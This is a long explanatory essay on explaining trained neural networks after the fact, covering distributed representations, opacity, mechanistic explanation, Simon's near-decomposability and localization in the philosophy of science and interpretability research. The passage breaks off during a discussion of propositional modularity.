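# Explaining distributed systems such as neural networks after the fact

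## What a distributed system is and what explaining it afterwards means

A neural network is a large set of simple, connected units, each of which turns the signals it receives into a signal of its own. Brains contain networks of nerve cells. Artificial neural networks are mathematical models, nearly always implemented in software, and they underlie most current systems that recognise images, play games or produce text. A network's behaviour comes from many units acting together. No unit controls the rest, and usually no single place holds a given fact or rule. Explaining a network's output therefore differs from explaining the output of a conventional program, where a programmer can usually find the lines of code responsible.

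### Units, weights and training

In an artificial network a unit is a small calculation. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's *activation*. Units sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. For a whole layer the calculation is

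h = f(Wx + c)

where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the table of weights (one row per unit), c the list of biases, f the fixed function, which acts on each entry separately, and h the resulting list, or vector, of activations. A common choice of f replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a unit receives 2 and 1, and has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.3. The sum is 1 − 1 + 0.3, so the activation is 0.3. If the second input were 2, the sum would be −0.7 and the activation zero. Without f, a stack of layers would do no more than one layer can, because weighted sums of weighted sums are again weighted sums.

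*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) describes an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. The network receives each image as a set of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and outputs the category with the highest final probability. In clinical use, its output matched expert assessments 90% of the time.

The developers produced the weights that do this by training the network on 41,479 mammograms, not by setting them by hand. Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs the network on an example whose right answer is on record, measures the error, works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce that error, and shifts all the weights slightly. It repeats this many times. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations are new each time. Lillicrap and Kording (2019),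 in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that the trained network has millions of weights.

### Distributed storage

The most obvious way to represent things in a network is to give each thing its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation (others say "localist"). They contrast it with a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in representing many items. Usage has never been uniform, and *Distributed Representation* (1989), a philosophy dissertation, complained that researchers were finding distributed representations in diverse places and characterising them just as diversely. The definition from Hinton and colleagues is the one that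 matters for explanation because, under it, units and meanings do not match one to one.

Two units are enough to see how this works. Let a and b be the amounts of two properties, say how red and how round a thing is, and let the units carry

u₁ = (a + b)/√2 and u₂ = (a − b)/√2

With a alone (a = 1, b = 0) the units read (0.71, 0.71). With b alone they read (0.71, −0.71), and with both they read (1.41, 0). Someone who watches only u₁ cannot tell red from round, since it reads 0.71 in either case. Someone who watches only u₂ sees zero when the thing has both properties and also when it has neither. So neither unit stands for either property. Yet no information has gone missing:

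(u₁ + u₂)/√2 = a and (u₁ − u₂)/√2 = b

Both properties can be recovered exactly, whatever their amounts. A distributed representation can still be read, but the reader has to look at combinations of units instead of single ones. If one plots u₁ against u₂, property a lies along one diagonal and property b along the other. The next layer of a network can also read the properties, since this takes only a weighted sum. The example leaves out f, which in its common form would set negative values to zero. Removing u₂ does not completely erase either property, but it leaves only their sum, from which the two can't be told apart.

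The example is easier to explain than a real network in two ways. The right combinations are given, whereas training does not produce a record of them. The example also has as many units as properties, but a real layer may store more properties than it has units (superposition), in which case they cannot in general all be recovered exactly.

Why a network should use such a code at all is a fair question, and Hinton and colleagues answered it with a piece of geometry. Suppose on–off units have to record where a point lies in a space of k dimensions, and each unit comes on whenever the point falls inside its own zone. Small zones that do not overlap give a local code. Large overlapping ones give a distributed code, and it turns out to be more precise. The code changes whenever the point crosses the edge of a zone, and a line through the space crosses more edges when the zones are bigger. With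 n zones of radius r, accuracy is proportional to

n · r^(k−1)

so in six dimensions doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. Each unit has become vaguer, and the combination of active units far more specific. The advantage holds only while few points are present at once; when points crowd together, the pattern no longer shows which of them are there.

Long-term storage in the weights is distributed too. In the kind of network that Hinton and colleagues had in mind, a pattern that is not currently active does not exist anywhere. The network can re-create it because the connection strengths are right, but every connection helps to store many patterns, so no memory has its own location. In their example, training adds the fact that chimpanzees like onions by slightly changing many weights on the connections from the units that are active for "chimpanzee". Many of the same units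 are active for "gorilla", so the network also becomes more likely to represent gorillas as liking onions, although nobody put that in. With one unit per animal, the change would not have affected gorillas. This sort of generalisation is a large part of why distributed codes are useful, but it also makes it harder to find out later where a particular belief came from.

A distributed system can still divide labour on a larger scale. Hinton and colleagues described representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They expected different modules to handle, for example, mental images and sentence structure, with distributed patterns inside each module.

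### Control and order

Distributed storage concerns where information is held in a system. People often confuse it with having no part that directs the others, or with having no hierarchy, but a system can easily have one of these properties without having all three.

A system can combine distributed storage with central control, or local storage with no controller. *Grounding cognition*, an article on control in living organisms, describes the usual picture of central control as a pyramid with many low-level controllers, fewer higher ones and a single one on top, as in an army. A conventional computer has something similar in the processor that carries out a program's instructions. The processor would still run everything if the program kept all its records in the distributed two-unit code above. In the best-known early network model of word recognition, each word has its own unit, and the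 units excite and inhibit one another with nothing supervising them.

A trained network has no controller. Each unit responds to the numbers that reach it, and the units in the final layer, which produces the answer, work the same way. The training procedure uses a single error score to adjust every weight, but that score plays no part once the finished network runs.

Deep networks are hierarchical in the sense that their layers have an order. In networks that recognise images, units in early layers typically respond to edges, and those in later layers to shapes and then to whole objects. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* describes a comparable sequence in the brain's visual system, where the area V1 represents local orientation and part of the later area V4 represents complex shapes. Coming later in such a sequence does not mean controlling what comes before. *Scaffolding layered control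 architectures through constraint closure* reserves "hierarchy of control" for arrangements in which each higher unit is the "boss of" lower ones, and distinguishes this from a hierarchy of parts made of smaller parts. In *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks*, Hilgetag and Goulas (2020) count at least four senses of the word in descriptions of the visual cortex alone, and recommend more specific terms. The term "order of processing" is specific enough for a deep network.

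McCulloch (1945), in *A heterarchy of values determined by the topology of nervous nets*, used the word *heterarchy* for a system without a top. He considered an animal that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These circular preferences do not fit a hierarchy of ends, in which each end can inhibit all those below it and one end takes priority over all the others. McCulloch drew a nervous net that would produce such preferences and concluded that six neurons are enough to make an organism unpredictable to any theory that puts its values on one scale.

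Later writers extended the idea from preferences to control. *Hierarchy or Heterarchy of Mammalian Circadian Timekeepers?* applies it to systems in which the controlled parts also control their controllers, using the daily clock of mammals as its example. Researchers long treated one small region of the brain, the suprachiasmatic nucleus, as the master clock, but tissues throughout the body have clocks too, and the article suggests that the brain's is just one of them, specialised in information about light. Ant colonies are a familiar case outside the nervous system, since no ant directs the others, not even the queen. A plain layered network also has no highest authority, but it is not a heterarchy in this strict sense because its signals run only forwards.

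### Explaining after the fact

People can make a model understandable by designing it to be readable, or they can train whatever works best and explain it later. The credit-scoring company FICO took the first approach. It trained its models with logistic regression, which essentially adds up weighted inputs such as the debt ratio and the number of late payments, and cited interpretability as a reason. The second approach produces a *post-hoc explanation*, which is made after the system was built or trained and doesn't rely on a design meant to be readable. Many post-hoc methods fit a second, simpler model to the relation between the inputs and the predictions, as *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) describes.

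Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, described three properties that might make a model readable. The first is that a person can step through the entire calculation in a reasonable time. The second is that every input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning of its own. The third is that the training algorithm is understood well enough to prove that it will settle on a unique solution. No family of models has these properties automatically. Lipton observed that a very deep decision tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

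Some authors use "post-hoc" more narrowly. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) limits the term to explanations of how a model behaved and why, and counts accounts of its inner workings as transparency. But many researchers now study the insides of trained networks to find out how they function, and a definition based on timing also covers their work. Lipton conceded that the division is not absolute. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should rely on post-hoc explanations when a readable model is available.

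Opacity makes a later explanation necessary. The standard definition comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on whether and why one should accept the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Opacity is relative to the person, so a mind with vastly more memory and speed than ours might find the same process transparent.

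It is difficult to say which elements are relevant. Beisbart (2021) poses a dilemma in *Opacity thought through*. If the elements are large stretches of the calculation, there are few enough for a scientist to know their outcomes, so the process is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. The same problem arises for a neural network, where anyone with the file can look up any multiplication without understanding the network any better. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This definition fits neural networks better because it allows a system to be opaque even when every part of it can be inspected.

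### Why knowing every weight is not enough

A trained network can be such a system. Lillicrap and Kording point out that its owners have a complete description of it, since they have all the weights and elementary operations and can inspect any activation. Yet they could not say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by referring to these numbers. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape" in which its user could not recognise the turbulence or the temperature.

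Erasmus and colleagues partly disagree. A network's classification of a particular mammogram can be deduced from all its weights, its architecture and the numbers that encode the image. On one long-established account, to explain an event is to derive it from laws and facts, and they argue that the length of the derivation does not matter. In their view, complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, but it remains an explanation. The remedy is *interpretation*, which turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

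They are right that everything about the output has a cause, and the disagreement is partly about what "explanation" means. Neither side thinks that the list of weights gives anyone understanding. But a doctor who asks why the network classified this scan as dense wants to know what made the difference in this case. The list doesn't show that, because the network uses the same millions of weights for every scan.

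In the two-unit example, someone who has the readings 0.71 and −0.71 and knows every weight that produced them can check the arithmetic, but they do not know that the thing is round and not red until they find out which combination of units goes with which property. In a real network, someone has to discover those combinations, and they may not be simple. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports that the obvious components of a network, such as single neurons and parameters, often do not map cleanly onto roles that are meaningful to people.

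There may also be a limit to how short a good description can be. Lillicrap and Kording note that three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although the game can run in 255,168 different ways. Nobody has found comparably short rules for Go. When they wrote, image-recognition networks had not been compressed below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the compressed versions were not readable. Lillicrap and Kording conjectured that this is because the world is full of particulars that no rule will generate, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns hold them. They allowed that someone might yet find an intermediate language for describing how trained networks work. A limit on length would also apply mainly to descriptions complete enough to replace the network. An explanation of why a network classified one mammogram as dense can leave out almost everything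 the network has stored about other mammograms.

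## Deciding what to explain and what counts as an explanation

How much an explanation can leave out depends on what it is meant to explain, which philosophers call the *explanandum*. People who ask for "an explanation of the network" may want to know why it produced one output, how it performs a general task, or why training gave it that ability, and a good answer to one of these questions is usually a poor answer to the others.

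### One classifier, three explananda

A doctor who asks why the mammogram classifier put one scan in the category "dense" rather than "heterogeneous" wants to know what made the difference in that image. It might be a bright area without which the network would have classified the scan as "heterogeneous".

An engineer might ask how the network rates density in any mammogram. The answer has to explain what groups of units do with a scan and how their results combine. Pointing to the bright area doesn't answer the question, because the network also rates scans without one.

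A hospital manager might ask why training produced a network that agrees with experts so often. Erasmus and colleagues answer this with an *inductive-statistical* explanation, which shows that an outcome was likely given a statistical law and the facts of the case. For example, a mutated BRCA1 gene helps explain a patient's breast cancer because it raises the probability of the disease. For the classifier, they cite the training procedure and a dataset of 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. This explanation doesn't require looking inside the finished network.

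The network agreed with experts 77% of the time in testing and 90% of the time in the clinic. If its weights were the same both times, the rise must come from differences in the images or in the expert judgments it was compared with, not from anything inside the network.

An explanation of one output can also be mistaken for an explanation of an ability. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), discuss CLIP, a network trained to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important parts of an image would correctly highlight the label, but this doesn't explain why CLIP goes by labels when the object is in plain view. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond to both images and text, which let them predict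 how it would classify other labelled objects.

Researchers also have to decide how much of a system to explain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes a language model from the system around it. The model is a network that gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The system adds a procedure for choosing tokens, and often tools or other models. If a chatbot repeats an error that its search tool returned, explaining the network alone won't show where the error came from.

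### Who is asking

Different people can need different explanations of the same output. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) borrows six roles from Tomsett and colleagues (2018) and their example of a system that estimates the risk of a loan. The bank teller who enters an applicant's details is an *operator*, and the employee who uses the result to decide on the loan is an *executor*. The applicant is the *decision-subject*. Earlier applicants, whose records trained the system, are *data-subjects*. The developers are its *creators*, and regulators and auditors are its *examiners*.

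The teller has to know what type of entry each field takes and which output to pass on, but doesn't need to know about weights. A developer who wants to improve the system has to find the internal variables that turn inputs into outputs, and be able to change them. A rejected applicant may want to know which changes to the application would have led to a loan. Kästner and Crook describe "counterfactual" methods as providing this information.

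Zednik considers it equally legitimate to explain a network in terms of its hardware, its weights, its internal representations or objects in its environment, though these explanations are not equally useful to everyone. People also need different degrees of precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a rough explanation may be enough to monitor a network, while a guarantee about its behaviour requires a far more exact one.

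Some philosophers go further and hold that something counts as an explanation only if it gives its audience understanding. Erasmus and colleagues reject this, as their view of complex networks requires. There is also a practical reason to separate explanation from understanding. An applicant may be satisfied with a simple story about income when the system actually relied on their home address. The audience can judge whether an explanation is useful, but its satisfaction is not evidence that the explanation is true.

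### Three kinds of transparency

Someone asking for an explanation can also specify which kind of knowledge they lack. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three kinds and argues that a person can have any one without the others.

*Algorithmic transparency* is knowledge of the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it because programmers have added "kludges", local patches that make the code work but have no basis in climate theory. After enough patches, nobody can be sure that the model still follows the algorithm in its description.

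*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey found coding errors by computing the same function with two standard software packages and comparing the results. Cosmologists had not noticed these errors, although they knew what both packages should compute.

*Run transparency* is knowledge of how a program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its measurements. Someone who knew only the algorithm and the code would find this corruption very hard to detect.

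A neural network lacks algorithmic transparency, even for owners who can inspect everything in it. Creel argues that a map of components helps little when the components are tiny, simple and extremely numerous. We understand the algorithm that trained the network, but not how the "algorithm" it learned produces a classification.

### Explanation by mechanism

Biologists and neuroscientists usually explain an ability by describing the mechanism behind it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) summed this up as "explaining why by explaining how". In the best-known definition, from Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000, quoted by Creel), a mechanism consists of entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one.

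The definition has three ingredients. *Entities* are the parts, with properties such as location and structure. *Activities* are what the parts do to bring about change. *Organisation* is the arrangement in space and time that lets the parts together produce the phenomenon being explained. In Erasmus and colleagues' example of protein synthesis, the entities include ribosomes and messenger RNA, and the activities include their binding to each other. The process starts with this binding and ends when the ribosome releases the finished protein. A list of the molecules would not explain how a cell makes proteins, because it would omit what they do and in what order.

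Parts can have mechanisms of their own, so an explanation has to stop somewhere. Machamer and colleagues observed that it usually "bottoms out" at parts that researchers in the field treat as unproblematic. For the mammogram classifier, Erasmus and colleagues stop at the network's architecture and leave out the computer's circuitry. The entities are units and layers, and the activities are receiving, transforming and sending signals. The process starts with an image and a configured network and ends with a category.

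They regard this as a genuine mechanistic explanation, and it meets the definition. But it would apply equally well to a network that tells cats from dogs. Explaining why this network can rate density requires finding the parts that matter for density. The usual strategies are decomposition and localization, and both can fail.

Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied how InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects curves. Kästner and Crook cite this work as a successful explanation, as does Rabiza (2026) in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). In the network's early layers, some units respond to small striped patches. Later units combine their signals to respond to lines and slight curves, and units later still combine those to respond to full curves. The explanation covers the parts involved, what they do and how they connect, and it applies to any image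 with a curve in it.

### The two-way test for parts

To test a claim that a certain group of units is part of the mechanism for detecting curves, it helps to start with the simpler notion of a cause. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses an "interventionist" definition, under which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else in the system stays fixed. Under this definition, X can cause Y without Y causing X. For example, turning a thermostat up warms the room, but lighting a fire in the room doesn't turn the thermostat's dial.

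The relation between a part and the whole it belongs to is different. Craver, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), proposed a two-way test that he called *mutual manipulability*. The activity of a component X belongs to the mechanism for a system's behaviour if X is part of the system and

- some intervention on X's activity would change the behaviour of the whole, and
- some intervention on the behaviour of the whole would change X's activity.

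The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, passes both halves of the test for memory. Damage to it impairs people's ability to form new memories, and its activity changes when an experimenter asks people to memorise something. The heart passes only the first half. Memory fails if the heart stops, but memorising a list of words has little effect on the heart. The test therefore separates working parts of memory from background conditions such as a beating heart.

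In a network, a researcher could hold the supposed curve units at zero and see whether the network stops responding to curves. The researcher could then have the network detect curves, by showing it images with and without them, and see whether the units respond differently. A weight would fail this second half of the test because it stays the same for every input, but the signal that passes through it would not. The test therefore applies to what a part does during the task, and a fixed setting can affect the result without being an activity.

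The second half is awkward, though, because the only normal way to make a network detect a curve is to give it an image, and the image reaches the early units before the network as a whole has detected anything. The apparent intervention on the whole is therefore an ordinary cause acting on its parts. Units may also respond to curved images because of something else in those images. Passing this half is weak evidence by itself, and the researcher needs the first half to show that the units' response makes a difference.

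### Sketches

Few explanations of complex systems describe every part. Piccinini and Craver (2011) used the term *mechanism sketch* for an account that describes a system's functions but omits some of the structures that perform them. A sketch of the mammogram classifier could be: "Early layers find edges, later layers find tissue patterns, and the last layer turns these into a density category." This divides the task into steps but doesn't identify the units that carry out each one.

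A sketch can guide research because its gaps show what to look for. It can also mislead if readers mistake a label such as "finds tissue patterns" for a finding. Researchers might search the later layers and find nothing that fits the label. Proposing a sketch means claiming that suitable parts exist, and it should be possible to discover that they don't.

### Marr's levels and explanation by laws

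AI researchers also often use a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these levels to neural networks. The *computational* level concerns the goal of the computation, such as sorting mammograms by density, and why that goal is appropriate. The *algorithmic* level concerns the representations and the steps that turn input into output. The *implementation* level concerns how a physical system carries out those steps, which for a network means matrix multiplication (the weighted sums of whole layers) and the chips that perform it. The complete description that a network's owners already have belongs to this lowest level, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the missing explanations in the two levels above it.

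Marr's levels are three kinds of question about one system, so they differ from the levels of a mechanism, which are parts nested inside larger parts. One can ask all three questions about InceptionV1 as a whole and again about a curve detector inside it. A mechanistic explanation of a network mostly answers the algorithmic question, and also identifies which parts of the network carry out each step.

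The argument that a network's weights and input explain its output relies on a different tradition, the *deductive-nomological* account of Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), which requires deducing the thing explained from true premises, at least one of them a law. For example, the movement of a steel ball across a table is explained by the law that magnets attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet near. For a network, the weights and the rule for choosing the most probable category take the place of laws.

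A valid deduction can contain premises that are irrelevant to explaining its conclusion, which is a well-known problem for treating deductions as explanations. From "all hexed salt dissolves in water" and "this salt was hexed" it follows that the salt will dissolve in water, but the hex has nothing to do with why it dissolves. Erasmus and colleagues accept that such premises make an explanation much worse, but they deny that the complexity of an accurate network is irrelevant in this way. Their position is reasonable for the network's behaviour in general but less convincing for its output on a single mammogram. If a unit's activation is zero for that scan, the weights on its outgoing connections are multiplied by zero and add nothing to the result. The full derivation still includes those weights, without marking them as irrelevant.

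Millière and Buckner make the related argument that a complete mathematical description of a language model only re-describes what needs explaining, whereas a mechanism also shows where one could intervene to change the behaviour. This is a good reason to prefer mechanisms when the aim is to repair or control a network, but a weaker one when the aim is only to confirm that a given output follows from the weights.

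### Whether a trained network is a mechanism

Some philosophers would object that a trained network is not the sort of thing that can have a mechanism. In Rabiza's account, the objection starts from Craver's demand that a full mechanistic explanation specify all the relevant parts and operations, with no gaps or placeholders. The usual description of a network includes nothing physical. The same network can run on very different machines, and ordinary hardware has no physical node for each unit, because the processor computes the activations through operations on tables of numbers. Only "neuromorphic" chips might have one physical node per unit.

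Rabiza replies that a description of a network is a mechanism sketch. It omits the hardware but still constrains it, since any machine that runs the network must be able to distinguish the relevant states and change them in the right way. The omitted details rarely matter to people who want to understand or improve the network. He allows exceptions, such as a large language model on a smartphone, where the hardware affects performance.

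His other reply is that some mechanisms are purely functional. He takes the argument from Piccinini (2015), who considered Turing machines, the imaginary computers of mathematical logic. A Turing machine has a tape and a device that moves along it, reading and writing letters. The functions and organisation of these parts explain what the machine computes, even if nobody has ever built one. A network has parts, functions and organisation in the same sense.

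Neither reply will satisfy someone who insists on physical detail. Rabiza leaves open what kind of thing a network ultimately is and argues that researchers can get good results by searching it for mechanisms either way. The curve detector supports this claim about method, but a critic could accept the claim and still call the result a functional analysis.

The objection proves less than it seems to. A network running on a computer is a physical process. When a researcher overwrites one of its activations, the contents of a memory chip change, and the output may change too. A unit may have no permanent place on the chip, but that is a problem only if a part must have a fixed location. If a classification ever depended on a hardware fault, the explanation would have to include that fault.

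### What a mechanistic explanation of a network should deliver

Kästner and Crook think an explanation should describe a network's *functional organisation*, meaning how its relevant components work together to produce its behaviour, in enough detail to predict what it will do in new situations. They don't consider a collection of results from separate methods sufficient, but they do want several sources of evidence, because researchers who rely on one technique can easily see what they expect to see.

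The work on curves illustrates this standard. The researchers first generated images that excite each unit as strongly as possible, and grouped the units by what these images looked like. They then checked the units' responses to natural photographs. To test whether the units detected curves in general and not just a few specific curved objects, they used artificial curves and found that the responses did not depend on fill or colour. Finally, one of them followed the explanation to set the weights of an empty network by hand, and the resulting curve detectors behaved much like the originals.

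This is strong evidence about curves but much weaker evidence that anyone can explain a network "as a whole", which is what Kästner and Crook hope for. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and by Rabiza's figures InceptionV1 has between five and six million, so the explanation covers roughly 1% of the network's parameters. In reply to such worries, Kästner and Crook argue that patterns recur within a network and that useful explanations need not describe every parameter. They also concede that the work takes a lot of resources and might be worth doing only where the stakes are high.

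Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation in *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that looks for mechanisms in trained networks. The explanation must be about the model, not the surrounding system. It must be "ontic", meaning it refers to things that really exist and not only to convenient fictions. It must be causal-mechanistic, following the process from input to output without unexplained gaps, and it must be falsifiable.

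They also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can match a network. It is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs. It is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that, for inputs of a given kind, the activations it predicts at each layer are also close to the network's own. Suppose a network adds three numbers by first adding a and b, and then c, but someone explains that it first adds b and c, and then a. With the inputs 1, 2 and 4, both procedures give 7, but after the first step the network has 3 where the explanation predicts 6. Testing only the outputs could not reveal the mistake, because the two procedures give the same output for every input.

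Matching a network's steps isn't enough to explain it, because a copy of the network would match every activation and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat explanations as a kind of compression that must also help people understand the network. A shorter explanation will usually match the network less closely, and how much mismatch is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for.

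### A checklist for an offered explanation

The first three questions apply to any explanation of a network, and the rest to those that claim to describe a mechanism.

1. Does it explain one output, an ability or the result of training, and is that what the person asked about?
2. Does the behaviour come from the network itself, or from the system, data or hardware around it?
3. Is it in terms that the person can use, and precise enough for the purpose?
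4. Does it say which parts are involved, what they do and how they connect, or does it only describe the behaviour again in other words?
5. Has anyone changed the supposed parts and seen the behaviour change, and do those parts respond differently when the network does the task?
6. If it is a sketch, does it show where the gaps are?
7. Do its intermediate steps match the network's, and for which inputs has someone checked?
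8. What result would show that it is wrong?

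## Judging whether the system can be divided into parts

A mechanistic explanation can succeed only if the system has parts whose functions we can tell apart. *Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 2010) uses cases from cell biology, genetics and neuroscience to describe two strategies biologists have used to find such parts. *Decomposition* means dividing a system into parts, or its task into sub-tasks. *Localization* means assigning a sub-task to a particular part. Bechtel and Richardson treat both as heuristics that often work but can fail.

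### Strong and weak links

In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, described a kind of system that suits these strategies. Suppose that a list of numbers x gives the state of a system, and that the state changes according to

dx/dt = Ax

The entry in row i and column j of the table A gives the effect of variable j on the rate at which variable i changes. If the variables fall into two groups, A has four blocks:

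A = [A₁ E₁; E₂ A₂]

where the semicolon starts a new row. A₁ and A₂ contain the links inside each group, and E₁ and E₂ contain the links between the groups. If the E blocks contain only zeros, the groups never affect each other. Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the links between its groups are weak compared with those inside them, but not negligible.

His illustration was a building that loses no heat to the outside and has well-insulated rooms. Suppose it has two rooms with two cubicles each. Heat passes easily between cubicles in the same room, and a hundred times more slowly through the wall to the cubicle on the other side. With time in hours, the temperature of the first cubicle follows

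dx₁/dt = (x₂ − x₁) + 0.01(x₃ − x₁)

where x₂ is the other cubicle in its room and x₃ the one behind the wall. The other three cubicles have matching equations. Let the first room start at 30 and 20 degrees and the second at 12 and 8. After three hours both cubicles in the first room are at about 24.6 degrees and both in the second at about 10.4. Each room has settled close to its own average, almost as if the other room did not exist. After ten days the rooms are at 17.6 and 17.4.

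To follow the slow change nobody needs four thermometers. If m₁ and m₂ are the average temperatures of the rooms, then

dm₁/dt = 0.01(m₂ − m₁)

and the individual cubicles have dropped out. In the short run each group behaves almost independently, and in the long run it affects the others only through a summary of its state. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, showed that one can represent any such system as a set of independent subsystems plus a smaller system with one variable for each of them. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, treats processes that move in steps with fixed probabilities. After fairly few steps, it hardly matters where inside a group the process started, although it still matters in which group.

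A researcher could try the same thing on a trained network by sorting its units into groups with strong weights within them and weak weights between them. These groups are only a rough guide, because the network is nonlinear and a large weight has no effect while the unit it leads from is inactive.

The sorting can also fail because single units are the wrong variables. Take the two-unit code for redness (a) and roundness (b) from the start, and suppose that a and b fade independently, with da/dt = −a and db/dt = −3b. Written in terms of the units, the same process is

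du₁/dt = −2u₁ + u₂ and du₂/dt = u₁ − 2u₂

Each unit now depends heavily on the other, and grouping the units cannot separate them. Yet the system divides perfectly into two parts, each a combination of units. So a network can have separate parts even if we find no separate units.

### Why expect parts at all

Bechtel's *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* retells Simon's argument that complex systems would usually turn out to be nearly decomposable. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of about 1,000 pieces, with a 1% chance of interruption at each step. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart at each interruption, so he finishes 44 watches in a million attempts. Hora first builds stable assemblies of about ten pieces, then combines them, and completes 90% of her assemblies without interruption. If evolution works like Hora, organisms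 should consist of fairly independent parts.

Bechtel doubts that evolution often works this way. Mitochondria descend from a cell that another early cell absorbed, and the two became so integrated that some of the mitochondrion's genes moved to the host. More often, evolution duplicates an existing part, and the copies then specialise while staying connected. At least as many connections run backwards through the brain's supposed processing stages as run forwards. Bechtel concludes that brain regions are specialised but do not form a nearly decomposable system.

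The argument applies even less well to artificial networks, since training starts with all the units in place and adjusts all the weights together, rather than joining finished sub-assemblies. Other pressures may favour separate parts. Povich and Craver point out in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* that networks with densely connected groups and sparse links between them keep working better under random damage, but ordinary training need not involve such damage. They also accept that a regular network of simple nodes can be a mechanism with no modules between the single node and the whole.

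### From single locations to interconnected networks

Bechtel and Richardson placed explanations on a spectrum according to how separate the parts are. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) illustrates this spectrum with research on language. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area at the front of the brain. This was a *direct localization*, which assigns a whole ability to a single part. In 1874 Carl Wernicke proposed a *complex localization*, distinguishing several language tasks and placing them in different areas. Complex localizations assume that signals run forwards from one part to the next. When researchers discover feedback, they have to describe an *integrated system*, in which the parts still have their own tasks but continually change how the others work.

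The visual system of the macaque monkey is integrated. Felleman and Van Essen (1991) listed 32 regions in it, with roughly 300 sets of connections between them, about a third of those possible. Different regions nevertheless respond to colour, shape and movement.

Bechtel and Richardson put interconnected networks at the far end of the range, among the systems hardest to divide into parts. These include connectionist networks, which are neural networks used as models of the mind. A single unit in such a network adds up signals and passes on the result, which is not recognisably a sub-task of, say, reading. The pattern of connections explains most of what the network does, and there may be no unit that handles vowels.

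Some connectionist networks can be divided into parts. Bechtel describes a system by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) that contained three small networks and a fourth that selected which of them would respond. The task was to report either which letter was shown or where it was. The designers built the networks separately but did not assign these tasks to them. During training, a network with no hidden units (units between the input and the output) came to handle location, and one with hidden units came to handle identity.

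Damage to a network can also make its parts look more separate than they are. Neurologists speak of a *double dissociation* when one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A. Plaut and colleagues (1996) produced double dissociations by damaging a single connectionist network, so the pattern doesn't prove that the two abilities have separate pathways. Bechtel replies that different portions of that network must still have been doing different things, or damage to them would have had the same effects. He is right, but two portions can contribute differently without each ability having its own pathway.

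### Two networks that store facts

The best-known argument that localization fails in neural networks is about beliefs, and comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). When we explain each other's behaviour, we ordinarily treat a belief as a separate state with a definite content, which can cause actions and other beliefs. They call this *propositional modularity*. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A person can also have a belief that plays no part in reaching a particular conclusion. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied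 on either belief or both, and we assume that there is a fact about which he used.

Older computer models of memory can be divided into parts. In a "semantic network", each proposition has its own node with links to the concepts involved, so a programmer can delete one proposition without changing the rest. The programmer can also check which nodes became active during a search.

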